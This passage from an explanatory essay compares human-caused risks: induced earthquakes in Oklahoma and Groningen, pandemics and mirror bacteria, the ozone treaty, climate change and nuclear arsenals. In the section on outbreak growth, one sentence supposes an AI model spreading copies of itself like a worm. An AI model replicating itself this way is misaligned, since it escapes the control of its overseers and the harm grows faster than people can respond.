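where τ is the sideways stress on the fault, μ is the coefficient of friction, σ is the stress clamping the two sides together and *p* is the pressure of the fluid in the rock. Injecting water raises *p*, which weakens the clamp, so a fault that already carried natural strain can slip much earlier than it otherwise would have.

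The formula also suggests the remedy, which is to keep the extra pressure away from the faults. In 2015, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state regulator, ordered companies to fill the deepest parts of their disposal wells with cement so that the water would go into shallower rock. It also closed some wells and cut the volumes allowed in others. The US Geological Survey counted 887 earthquakes in 2015, 639 in 2016, 272 in 2017 and 154 in 2018, according to OU Daily, a student newspaper in Oklahoma. Murphy's *How an Oklahoma earthquake showed danger remains after years of quakes becoming less frequent*, which uses a lower threshold of magnitude 2.7, reports a fall from nearly 2,000 in 2015 to fewer than 40 in 2023.

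Companies were also pumping less oil by then, for economic reasons, so they had less water to get rid of. To separate the two effects, a team led by Robert Skoumal of the US Geological Survey modelled the earthquake rate with and without the cement plugs. Without them, the 2024 rate would have been about 4.4 times as high, according to the Seismological Society of America. If the model is right, the plugs alone prevented about three quarters of the earthquakes Oklahoma would otherwise have had that year.

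This is good evidence that people can control what they cause. No government has reduced the number of natural earthquakes, but Oklahoma's cut the number of human-made ones by more than 80% in three years. However, the regulator only had to ask companies to put the water somewhere else, not to give up the oil. Although the remedy was known from Oklahoma, earthquakes have become more common in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which has had six of magnitude 5 or more since 2020.

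### Groningen: from the first warning to closure

The remedy for the earthquakes in Groningen, a province in the north of the Netherlands, was to stop selling the gas. The province lies above one of the world's largest gas fields, where NAM, a gas company owned by Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting in 1963. The gas helped hold up the porous sandstone that contained it. As NAM removed the gas, the weight of the rock above compacted the sandstone unevenly on either side of the faults, straining them until they slipped.

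The largest earthquakes there have had low magnitudes. NL Times (2025) lists a 3.6 at Huizinge in 2012 and a 3.5 at Westeremden in 2006, and there have been several of 3.4 since. But they start only about 3 km down, under soft clay that can amplify the shaking. According to *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Dutch parliament's committee of inquiry into gas extraction in Groningen, the ground at Huizinge accelerated as sharply as it had in the natural magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond in 1992, which released about 2,000 times as much energy. By early 2023, people had made more than 267,000 damage claims.

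People in the area felt unexplained tremors in 1976. After a stronger one near Assen in 1986, a local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed gas extraction. A NAM spokesman called this "a fairy tale". In 1990, a study that NAM used in its defence put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in the next fifty years at under 10%. NAM and the national earthquake service, KNMI, accepted the link only in 1993. For years afterwards, officials treated 3.9 as the largest possible magnitude, although the study that produced that number estimated a 16% chance of a larger earthquake.

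The earthquake at Huizinge ended this complacency, at least among the regulators. In January 2013, State Supervision of Mines, which oversees the industry, advised the government to reduce gas extraction as soon as realistically possible. But NAM extracted a record amount that year. In May, GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, told the ministry that it could still limit the year's output, and in June officials told it to carry on.

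The Parliamentary Committee concluded that money had dominated the decisions. The field earned the Dutch state about €363 billion over sixty years, and Shell and ExxonMobil earned another €66 billion, according to DutchNews (2025). The state took 95% of the income on some of the gas. It was supposed to protect residents from an activity that helped fund its budget. The government could not have closed the field overnight because Dutch homes depended on the gas, but that does not explain how much gas was produced in 2013. GasTerra had been signing export contracts and persuading power stations to switch to Groningen gas, and it paid bonuses for selling as close to the legal limit as possible.

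The government began to cut extraction in 2014. After a magnitude 3.4 earthquake in 2018, it decided to stop by 2030, and after another earthquake in 2019, it brought the date forward. Production ended in October 2023, 37 years after Van der Sluis's warning and more than ten years after the regulator's, and a law permanently closed the field in April 2024. In April 2026, however, NL Times reported that a majority in the Netherlands supported keeping the wells.

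### The earthquakes that came after the gas stopped

Groningen's faults have kept slipping. The field had 43 earthquakes in 2023 and 36 in 2024, according to *Aardbevingen in en rondom het Groningenveld* (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei, 2025), a letter from the Dutch climate ministry to parliament. OOG TV's *KNMI* (2026) reports 31 in 2025. One of these, at Zeerijp that November, had a magnitude of 3.4 and led to more than 3,000 new damage reports.

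The latest figures cover the whole province, which also has smaller gas fields that are still producing. AardbevingNL's *Overzicht van Nederlandse aardbevingen* (2026) counts 24 earthquakes there by 27 November 2026, compared with 39 in all of 2025. The strongest recent one, of magnitude 2.8, struck near Zandeweer in August, according to DutchNews' *Earthquake of 2.8 shakes northern Groningen* (2026). On 1 December, KNMI's automatic system recorded a magnitude 1.7 earthquake at Loppersum.

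The earthquakes continue because pressure in the gas field is uneven. Extraction stopped earlier around Loppersum, in the north-west, than in the south, so more pressure remained there. Gas is now slowly moving south, so the pressure in the north-west keeps falling and the rock there keeps compacting, as it did during extraction. The mining regulator, SodM, told the government in *Nadere duiding van de Zeerijp beving op 14 november 2025* (2025) that this could last for decades and that no measure remained to limit or prevent it.

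The Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei describes a study of pumping nitrogen into the Groningen gas field to restore the pressure, which in theory could reduce the earthquakes around Loppersum fairly quickly. But the nitrogen would also cool the rock, which can set off earthquakes, and the models could not calculate this effect. The Netherlands also lacked enough nitrogen and the equipment to inject it, and would have had to reopen the field, so the government dropped the idea.

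A drop in the number of earthquakes may not reduce the danger in proportion. Seismologists describe the mix of small and large earthquakes with a number called the *b*-value. If *b* is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, and a lower *b* means that large ones make up a bigger share. Suppose a field has 12 earthquakes a year of magnitude 1.5 or more and *b* is 1. The expected number of magnitude 3.5 or more is then 12 × 10^(−2) = 0.12 a year. If the total halves to 6 but *b* drops to 0.85, the expected number is 6 × 10^(−1.7), which is still about 0.12. Gulia and Wiemer (2026), in *Confirming b-value spatial variations in Groningen gas field using machine-learning-derived seismic data*, found that a falling *b*-value in Groningen had offset the drop in activity. NAM is more optimistic and puts the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 3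 or more at about 13% in 2026 and 12% in 2027, according to OOG TV's *Kans op forse aardbeving van 3.0 of hoger in Groningen blijft bestaan* (2026).

Oklahoma has had a milder version of the same problem. Its largest recorded earthquake, a magnitude 5.8 at Pawnee, struck in September 2016, the year after the regulator's order, and a magnitude 5.1 earthquake followed in 2024. In Claims Journal (2019), the state seismologist predicted earthquakes for at least another decade "because earthquakes beget earthquakes". The climate and the ozone layer also respond slowly when people stop the emissions that harm them.

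Because people caused the Groningen earthquakes, the Dutch government could reduce their number by extracting less gas, a power nobody has over a natural fault. It also had far more lead time, because decades of small tremors came before the damaging ones, while a natural earthquake may give a few seconds' warning. The government let most of that time pass while gas revenue was high. It has now stopped extraction and has no further control over the earthquakes still to come, so people in Groningen, like people in Chile, depend on buildings that stay standing. By October 2026, 19,703 of the 27,938 addresses in the strengthening programme met the safety standard, according to OOG TV's *Versterking Groningse woningen loopt dit jaar weer achter op de planning* (2026). The agency in charge expects to finish in 2032, twenty years after the Huizinge earthquake.

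## Pandemics and the cost of acting late

Disease outbreaks, like earthquakes, can have natural or human causes. Most pandemics, which are outbreaks that spread across much of the world, probably began when a virus or bacterium passed from an animal to a person. At least one probably began with a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Once people are infecting one another, the origin of a disease makes little difference to how it spreads. Unlike an asteroid or a fault, a pathogen copies itself, so an outbreak becomes harder to stop the longer people wait.

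### How an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 2.5, one case leads to 2.5 new cases, those lead to 6.25, and the tenth round of infection has about 9,500 (2.5^10). If *R* is 0.8, 1,000 cases shrink to about 107 ten rounds later. To stop an outbreak, people have to push *R* below 1 and keep it there.

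*R* depends on how people behave and how many of them are immune, as well as on the germ. Call its value *R*₀ when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population then becomes immune and people mix evenly, each case infects only *R*₀ × (1 − *v*) others. That is below 1 when

*v* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

For smallpox, with an *R*₀ of about 5, the outbreak shrinks once more than 80% of people are immune.

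How fast an outbreak grows also depends on how long each round of infection takes. If cases double every *d* days, then after *t* days they have multiplied by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies them by

2^(7/3) ≈ 5.

If cases double every three days, a health ministry that could have acted at 100 cases faces about 500 after one week, 2,500 after two and 12,800 after three. By comparison, with ten years' warning of an asteroid, waiting a week increases the push needed to deflect it by about 0.2%.

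The official count also lags behind the outbreak. If infections grow fivefold each week and ten days pass between infection and a positive test, the true number of infections is about ten times the official count. At that rate, doubling a country's hospital beds delays running out of them by only three days. Waiting in the hope of avoiding restrictions also makes them last longer. If a lockdown halves new cases every week, each week of delay adds about sixteen days of lockdown.

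The same arithmetic applies to anything that copies itself, including a computer worm or an AI model that could spread its own copies. Early action takes little effort, but it has to be nearly complete. If a response removes 99.9% of the copies but doesn't slow the spread, ten doublings restore the original number. Growth eventually slows as the hazard runs out of people or machines to infect, but by then it has done most of its harm.

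### How countries eradicated smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it is the only human disease people have eradicated. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign, the disease was still infecting more than 10 million people a year.

The original plan to eradicate smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for this. He and his colleagues used missionaries' radios to find out which villages had cases, and vaccinated the people around each case. The outbreak ended long before they had reached everyone else. This method, known as ring vaccination, works because only the people near a case are about to catch the disease. It depends on finding the cases, so health workers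 in India searched more than 100 million homes. India had over 180,000 cases in 1974 and its last in May 1975.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. The WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated at the World Health Assembly in May 1980. The eradication campaign cost about $300 million.

Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. No animal carries it, so it could not return from the wild. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, and patients spread it mainly after they became visibly ill. The freeze-dried vaccine survived for weeks in tropical heat, and it usually worked even a few days after exposure, which gave vaccinators time to find a patient's contacts.

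Political cooperation also helped. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led it from 1967. The two countries had nuclear weapons aimed at each other, but neither gained anything from the survival of smallpox. Cooperation and a good vaccine are not enough on their own. The campaign against polio has had both but is decades past its target of 2000, partly because most people who catch polio have no symptoms and infect others without knowing it.

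Even smallpox hasn't entirely disappeared, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus. Any new outbreak would almost certainly have a human cause, as it did in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching smallpox from a laboratory in her building.

### COVID-19: late action and a fast vaccine

COVID-19 lacked the features that made smallpox easier to control. People could spread it before they felt ill, some never felt ill, and it also infects animals such as deer and mink. The WHO estimates that it directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

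Many scientists think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at a market in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals, because many of the earliest known cases clustered around it. Others, including the CIA, think it more likely came from a research laboratory in the city, though the CIA has low confidence in this view. China has not shared records that might settle the question.

Britain, a well-studied example of acting late, locked down on 23 March 2020. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by about 23,000, or 48%. For the United States, Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2020 that acting a week earlier would have prevented roughly half of the deaths recorded by early May.

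Simple arithmetic suggests a larger effect, since avoiding a fivefold increase should prevent 80% of the deaths. One reason for the difference is that many people were already staying at home before governments ordered them to, which had begun to slow the spread. The models' estimates also depend on the assumption that people would have obeyed just as well a week earlier, when the danger looked smaller. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but acting a week earlier would almost certainly have saved many lives.

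New Zealand closed its border on 19 March 2020 and locked down six days later, before anyone in the country had died of Covid-19. By the time the virus spread widely, in early 2022, more than 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses of vaccine. New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote island country, and its border rules kept many citizens out for months. But acting early prevented deaths as well as delaying them, because most people were vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus.

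Developers produced Covid-19 vaccines much faster than most experts had expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Researchers had already spent years studying related viruses, and governments paid for factories before the trials had finished. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

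Early action would still be necessary even with a much faster vaccine. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every three days, 100 days would be enough for one case to become about ten billion, more than the world's population. People would have to slow the spread by other means until the vaccine arrived.

### The 1977 influenza

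In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China. It reached the Soviet Union within months and then spread around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from people in 1957, when another type of influenza displaced it. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* reports that the new outbreak was generally mild and infected almost only people under 25, because older people had been exposed to the virus before. It did kill people, mostly older ones, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that estimates of the death toll vary widely.

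The best evidence that people reintroduced the 1977 influenza virus is that it was almost identical to samples from 1950. Influenza viruses accumulate copying errors at a fairly steady rate, so 27 years of circulation should have changed several per cent of its genetic sequence. Influenza also has no known dormant phase that would have let it survive unchanged inside a person. Most researchers therefore assume that somebody had kept it frozen in an unidentified laboratory, according to *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*.

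How it got out is less clear. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely explanations. Many, but not all, samples from the outbreak were sensitive to temperature, a trait associated with weakened vaccine strains.

*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* points out that no one has confirmed any of this. A more sceptical review, *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus*, accepts that a leak is possible but argues that the laboratory would have known about it and admitted it by now. This objection is weak, because a laboratory might not have known, and if it did, it had every reason to keep quiet. The review also observes that one of the virus's genes resembles a strain from 1947, so the virus was a mixture that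 could have formed naturally. This objection is better, but it doesn't explain how the other genes stayed almost unchanged for so long.

If the usual account is right, people could have prevented this pandemic by handling frozen virus samples or a vaccine more carefully. Once the virus had spread, nobody could eliminate it, and its descendants infected people every year until another H1N1 virus replaced them in 2009.

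### The call not to create mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which didn't yet exist. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things use one form for their DNA and the other for their proteins. In mirror bacteria, every such molecule would be reversed. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise these bacteria, which could then spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a large scale.

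Some of the signatories had hoped to make mirror organisms. They now recommended that nobody should, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was small. They argued that the organisms would be hard to contain or protect against, because laboratories have accidents, other people could repeat the work without its safeguards, and no treatment could reach every infected ecosystem. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) adds that there may be few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

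Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, is not convinced. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones, and he compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that it is uncertain how well mirror bacteria could evade the immune system, and that researchers want to test this without making any. But some questions, such as whether the bacteria would outcompete others in the wild, may be impossible to settle without creating them. This is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic could come at the same time as the harm.

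The call seems to have worked so far. According to Ireland, the signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, although as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project with that aim. Joseph Weizenbaum asked his students not to work on speech recognition, but other researchers built it anyway. Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than speech recognition, because they have few foreseeable uses and the signatories would let work on useful mirror-image molecules continue. Restraint would be much harder if mirror bacteria brought in as much money as Groningen's gas.

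Governments have begun to act, but mostly without binding rules. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for a global forum to agree on red lines before the technology is feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but acknowledges that stopping all such work by American organisations would take new legislation. No globally binding ban exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and scientists disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium the limit should be set. An international group with co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China is drafting proposals, according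 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

There is probably still time to act before mirror life is created. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts its creation ten to thirty years away, though Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that powerful AI could shorten the wait considerably, according to The Straits Times. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts this chance to act early with the case of nuclear weapons, which governments tried to bring under international control only after the first bombs had been used.

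### The four questions and the WHO pandemic agreement

People can stop some outbreaks even without a vaccine. SARS, a relative of COVID-19, infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800. Patients were most infectious when they were very ill, so health workers could find and isolate them, and this ended the outbreak by July 2003. The same measures may only slow a disease that people spread while they have no symptoms.

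Whether a warning comes in time depends as much on how quickly cases double as on how early it comes. In three weeks, cases that double every three days will double seven times, while cases that double every three weeks will double only once. Removing the original source doesn't end the harm, because closing a market or a laboratory has no effect on people who are already infecting one another.

The people best placed to give a warning may suffer for giving it. When scientists in South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, Britain, the United States and the European Union restricted travel from the region within days. Poorer countries also had a grievance over vaccines, since fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a single dose by the end of that year.

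The WHO pandemic agreement is meant to change these incentives. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries left the hardest part to an annex, under which they would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to the genetic data. Developing countries then couldn't hold a company to its obligations, because they wouldn't know who had used the data.

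The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Negotiators plan three more sessions between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026) and aim to put the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The United States, which helped lead the campaign against smallpox, withdrew from the negotiations in 2025 and has since left the WHO. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex on schedule, the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries ratify it, more than seven years after COVID-19 began to spread.

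## Ozone loss, climate change and nuclear weapons: three human-made risks compared

Governments have struggled to finish the pandemic agreement, but they have had some success against other dangers. They have ended most uses of the chemicals that thin the ozone layer but have slowed climate change only a little. They have got rid of most of the world's nuclear warheads but kept enough to kill a large part of humanity. People caused all three risks, so human origin can't explain why the results differ so much.

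### From the 1974 hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a form of oxygen that, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal Nature that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they are so stable that they neither burn nor poison anyone. The same stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃):

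Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a harmless compound.

At first this was only a prediction, and the manufacturers disputed it. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this loss, now known as the ozone hole.

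In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, although research flights over Antarctica were gathering the evidence that month. The first cuts were too small to save the ozone layer. But the parties could tighten the limits as they learned more, and IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains that such adjustments take effect without each country having to ratify them. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase CFCs out completely. Rich countries stopped in 1996 and developing countries in 2010.

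This is roughly the kind of decision Collingridge recommended, one that is easy to correct. The treaty now has 198 parties and has led countries to phase out around 99% of the substances it controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

### Why countries complied

Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, and a worldwide ban would keep rivals from undercutting them with cheap CFCs. Customers could still have refrigerators, because manufacturers could fill them with other gases.

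The replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't harm ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too. By July 2026, 173 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. Full compliance should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022).

The treaty also banned its members from trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew with each new member. The parties can also restrict trade with members that break the rules. They did so for the first time in November 2025, when they suspended trade with North Korea in HCFCs, an older group of CFC replacements.

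Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund that covers the added cost of switching. The fund now looks less secure. In November 2026 the parties agreed to provide $695 million for the next three years, according to VietnamPlus. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts funding for the current period at a record $965 million. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at about $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. The United States and others called that estimate inflated and complained that money from earlier rounds had gone unspent, so the cut may do less damage than it appears to.

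### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Countries also complied because others could catch them if they didn't. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11, mostly used to make foam, were rising, although no country had reported producing it since 2010.

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes how scientists detected a new source of CFC-11 from atmospheric measurements alone. The amount of the gas in the atmosphere fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. Old foams and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but not fast enough to explain the slowdown. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown. Because air takes about a year to mix across the equator, this meant the new source had to be in the north.

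Researchers narrowed the search using monitoring stations downwind of China, including one on the South Korean island of Jeju. Whenever the wind carried polluted air from the mainland, instruments measured the extra CFC-11 in it, and the researchers used weather models to trace where it came from. They calculated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, around 60% of the global increase, though with a wide margin of error.

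EIA, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, found out why. It obtained evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Traders told its investigators that CFC-11 was cheaper and better than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government then cracked down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global emissions fell by about a quarter in 2019, back to their level before the increase. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode would delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. The delay would have been much longer if the extra emissions had continued.

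NOAA (2021) calls the discovery "the first real test of the Montreal Protocol", and the treaty passed it. But the rise began in 2013, about five years before anyone exposed the producers. Scientists can measure such a gas precisely, but few regions have monitoring stations close enough to trace who is releasing it. In its 2022 assessment, NOAA concluded that the gaps in monitoring were too large to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. It also found that emissions of another gas, HFC-23, were as much as eight times larger than expected.

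### How long the ozone layer will take to recover

CFCs last so long that the ozone layer will recover decades after countries stopped making them. If a gas has an average lifetime of *T* years, the share left after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*T*).

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the air on average. About a third of the CFC-11 that was in the air in 2010 will therefore still be there in 2066, even without any further leaks. More than half of the CFC-12 will remain, because it lasts more than a century.

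The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Its size is weak evidence about the treaty's effect, because an unusually strong ring of polar winds caused much of it, and the 2025 hole was one of the smallest since 1992. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as many ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

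The slipping recovery date is more worrying. Lickley (2024) looked at when chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes should return to their 1980 level. The 2006 assessment put this at 2049 and the 2022 assessment at 2066, so the expected date slipped by 17 years in the 16 years between them.

The expected date of the ozone layer's recovery may move again. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because experts once thought that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that the use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They estimate that 3.6% usually leaks, and calculate that, without new measures, this would delay recovery over the middle latitudes from 2066 to 2073. Some of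 these chemicals are used to make plastics for car batteries and the newest refrigerants. In November 2025 the parties to the treaty postponed a decision on the chemicals.

### Climate change: some progress, far too slow

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), a report on the UN Environment Programme's latest review. The total was 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, although fossil fuel emissions rose, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. The World Meteorological Organization put the average temperature in 2025 at about 1.44°C above its late nineteenth-century level.

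The review projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies. The UN Environment Programme has put the equivalent projection at the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement at 3 to 3.5°C, so the outlook has improved only a little. The improvement came partly from cheaper technology. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, after governments in Germany, China and elsewhere had subsidised solar panels while they were still expensive. Governments had some control here because they helped create a competitively priced substitute for fossil fuels.

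Countries' climate pledges go a little further than their policies. If countries carried them out and then kept up similar efforts, warming would reach 2.6°C, or about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. To come as close as possible to the 1.5°C limit they agreed in Paris, they would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, but their pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%.

In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit collapsed in Antalya, Turkey. NHPR's *Climate change talks fall apart in final hours over fossil fuels* (2026) reports that the European Union insisted that the final text call for a move away from fossil fuels, which Saudi Arabia and some other oil producers opposed. These summits work by consensus, so nearly 200 countries had to agree. The United States, which had left the Paris Agreement in January, sent no delegation, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure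 represents a serious setback for global climate action*. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, said that the transition was happening anyway. He may be right, but the emissions figures don't yet show how fast.

### What would happen if emissions stopped

Warming depends mostly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The best estimate is about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes:

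warming ≈ 0.45°C × total emissions in trillions of tonnes.

People emit around 40 billion tonnes a year, so each year of delay adds roughly

0.45 × 0.04 = 0.018°C.

A week's delay in responding to an outbreak can multiply the number of cases by five, whereas a year's delay in acting on climate change adds about a fiftieth of a degree of warming. Climate change is therefore easier to slow, since late action still helps, but people can also neglect it more easily because no single year looks decisive.

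If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow, the global temperature would probably stop rising within a few years and then stay roughly level for centuries, because two effects nearly cancel. The oceans and plants would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would cool the planet, but the deep ocean would take in less heat as it slowly warmed, which would warm the surface. In 2020 Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models and found that the average temperature change fifty years after emissions stopped was −0.07°C, with individual models ranging from −0.36 to +0.29°C.

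Contrary to a common belief, past emissions have not already committed the world to much more warming. Most of the delay in stopping it comes from the economy, because people will go on using the power stations, cars and boilers they have already bought. Even after emissions stopped, ice sheets would keep melting and the sea would keep rising for centuries, and lowering the temperature would require removing carbon dioxide from the air. The UN review estimates that returning to 1.5°C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, and it is uncertain whether anyone can do that.

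### Sunstein's explanation, and an objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, compared the ozone treaty with the main climate treaty of its time in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2012. The United States had led the negotiations in Montreal, yet it never ratified Kyoto. Sunstein argues that the country followed its own interests both times.

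He cites a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits over the long run, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. For Kyoto, he cites an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. By these figures, the country would gain about $170 for each dollar spent on protecting ozone and about 4 cents for each dollar spent on Kyoto. Cutting CFCs was worth it for the United States even if no other country joined. Kyoto set no limits for China or India, so Americans would have paid a lot to slow global warming very slightly.

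Sunstein persuasively explains why the United States behaved as it did. Many Americans worried about both ozone loss and climate change, and his account also suggests why that concern was not enough.

However, his costs and benefits depend partly on policy. CFC replacements became cheap after governments gave companies a reason to develop them, as solar panels did later. The economist Scott Barrett has stressed that the ban on trade with countries outside the treaty made joining worthwhile even for those that cared little about ozone. Kyoto had no comparable measure. If a better-designed treaty can change what countries gain by joining, a poor ratio of costs to benefits is a reason to redesign the treaty, not proof that no treaty could work. Even under a better treaty, though, Saudi Arabia would have far more to lose from a world without oil than DuPont lost by giving up CFCs.

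### Nuclear weapons: fewer warheads, the same half hour

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. By January 2025 the total had fallen by more than 80%, to about 12,200, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade.

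Treaties produced only part of this fall. The Cold War ended, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without inspections. The United States later bought uranium that had been taken from roughly 20,000 dismantled Soviet warheads and diluted for use in power stations. The sales continued for two decades, disposing of the material at a profit for Russia.

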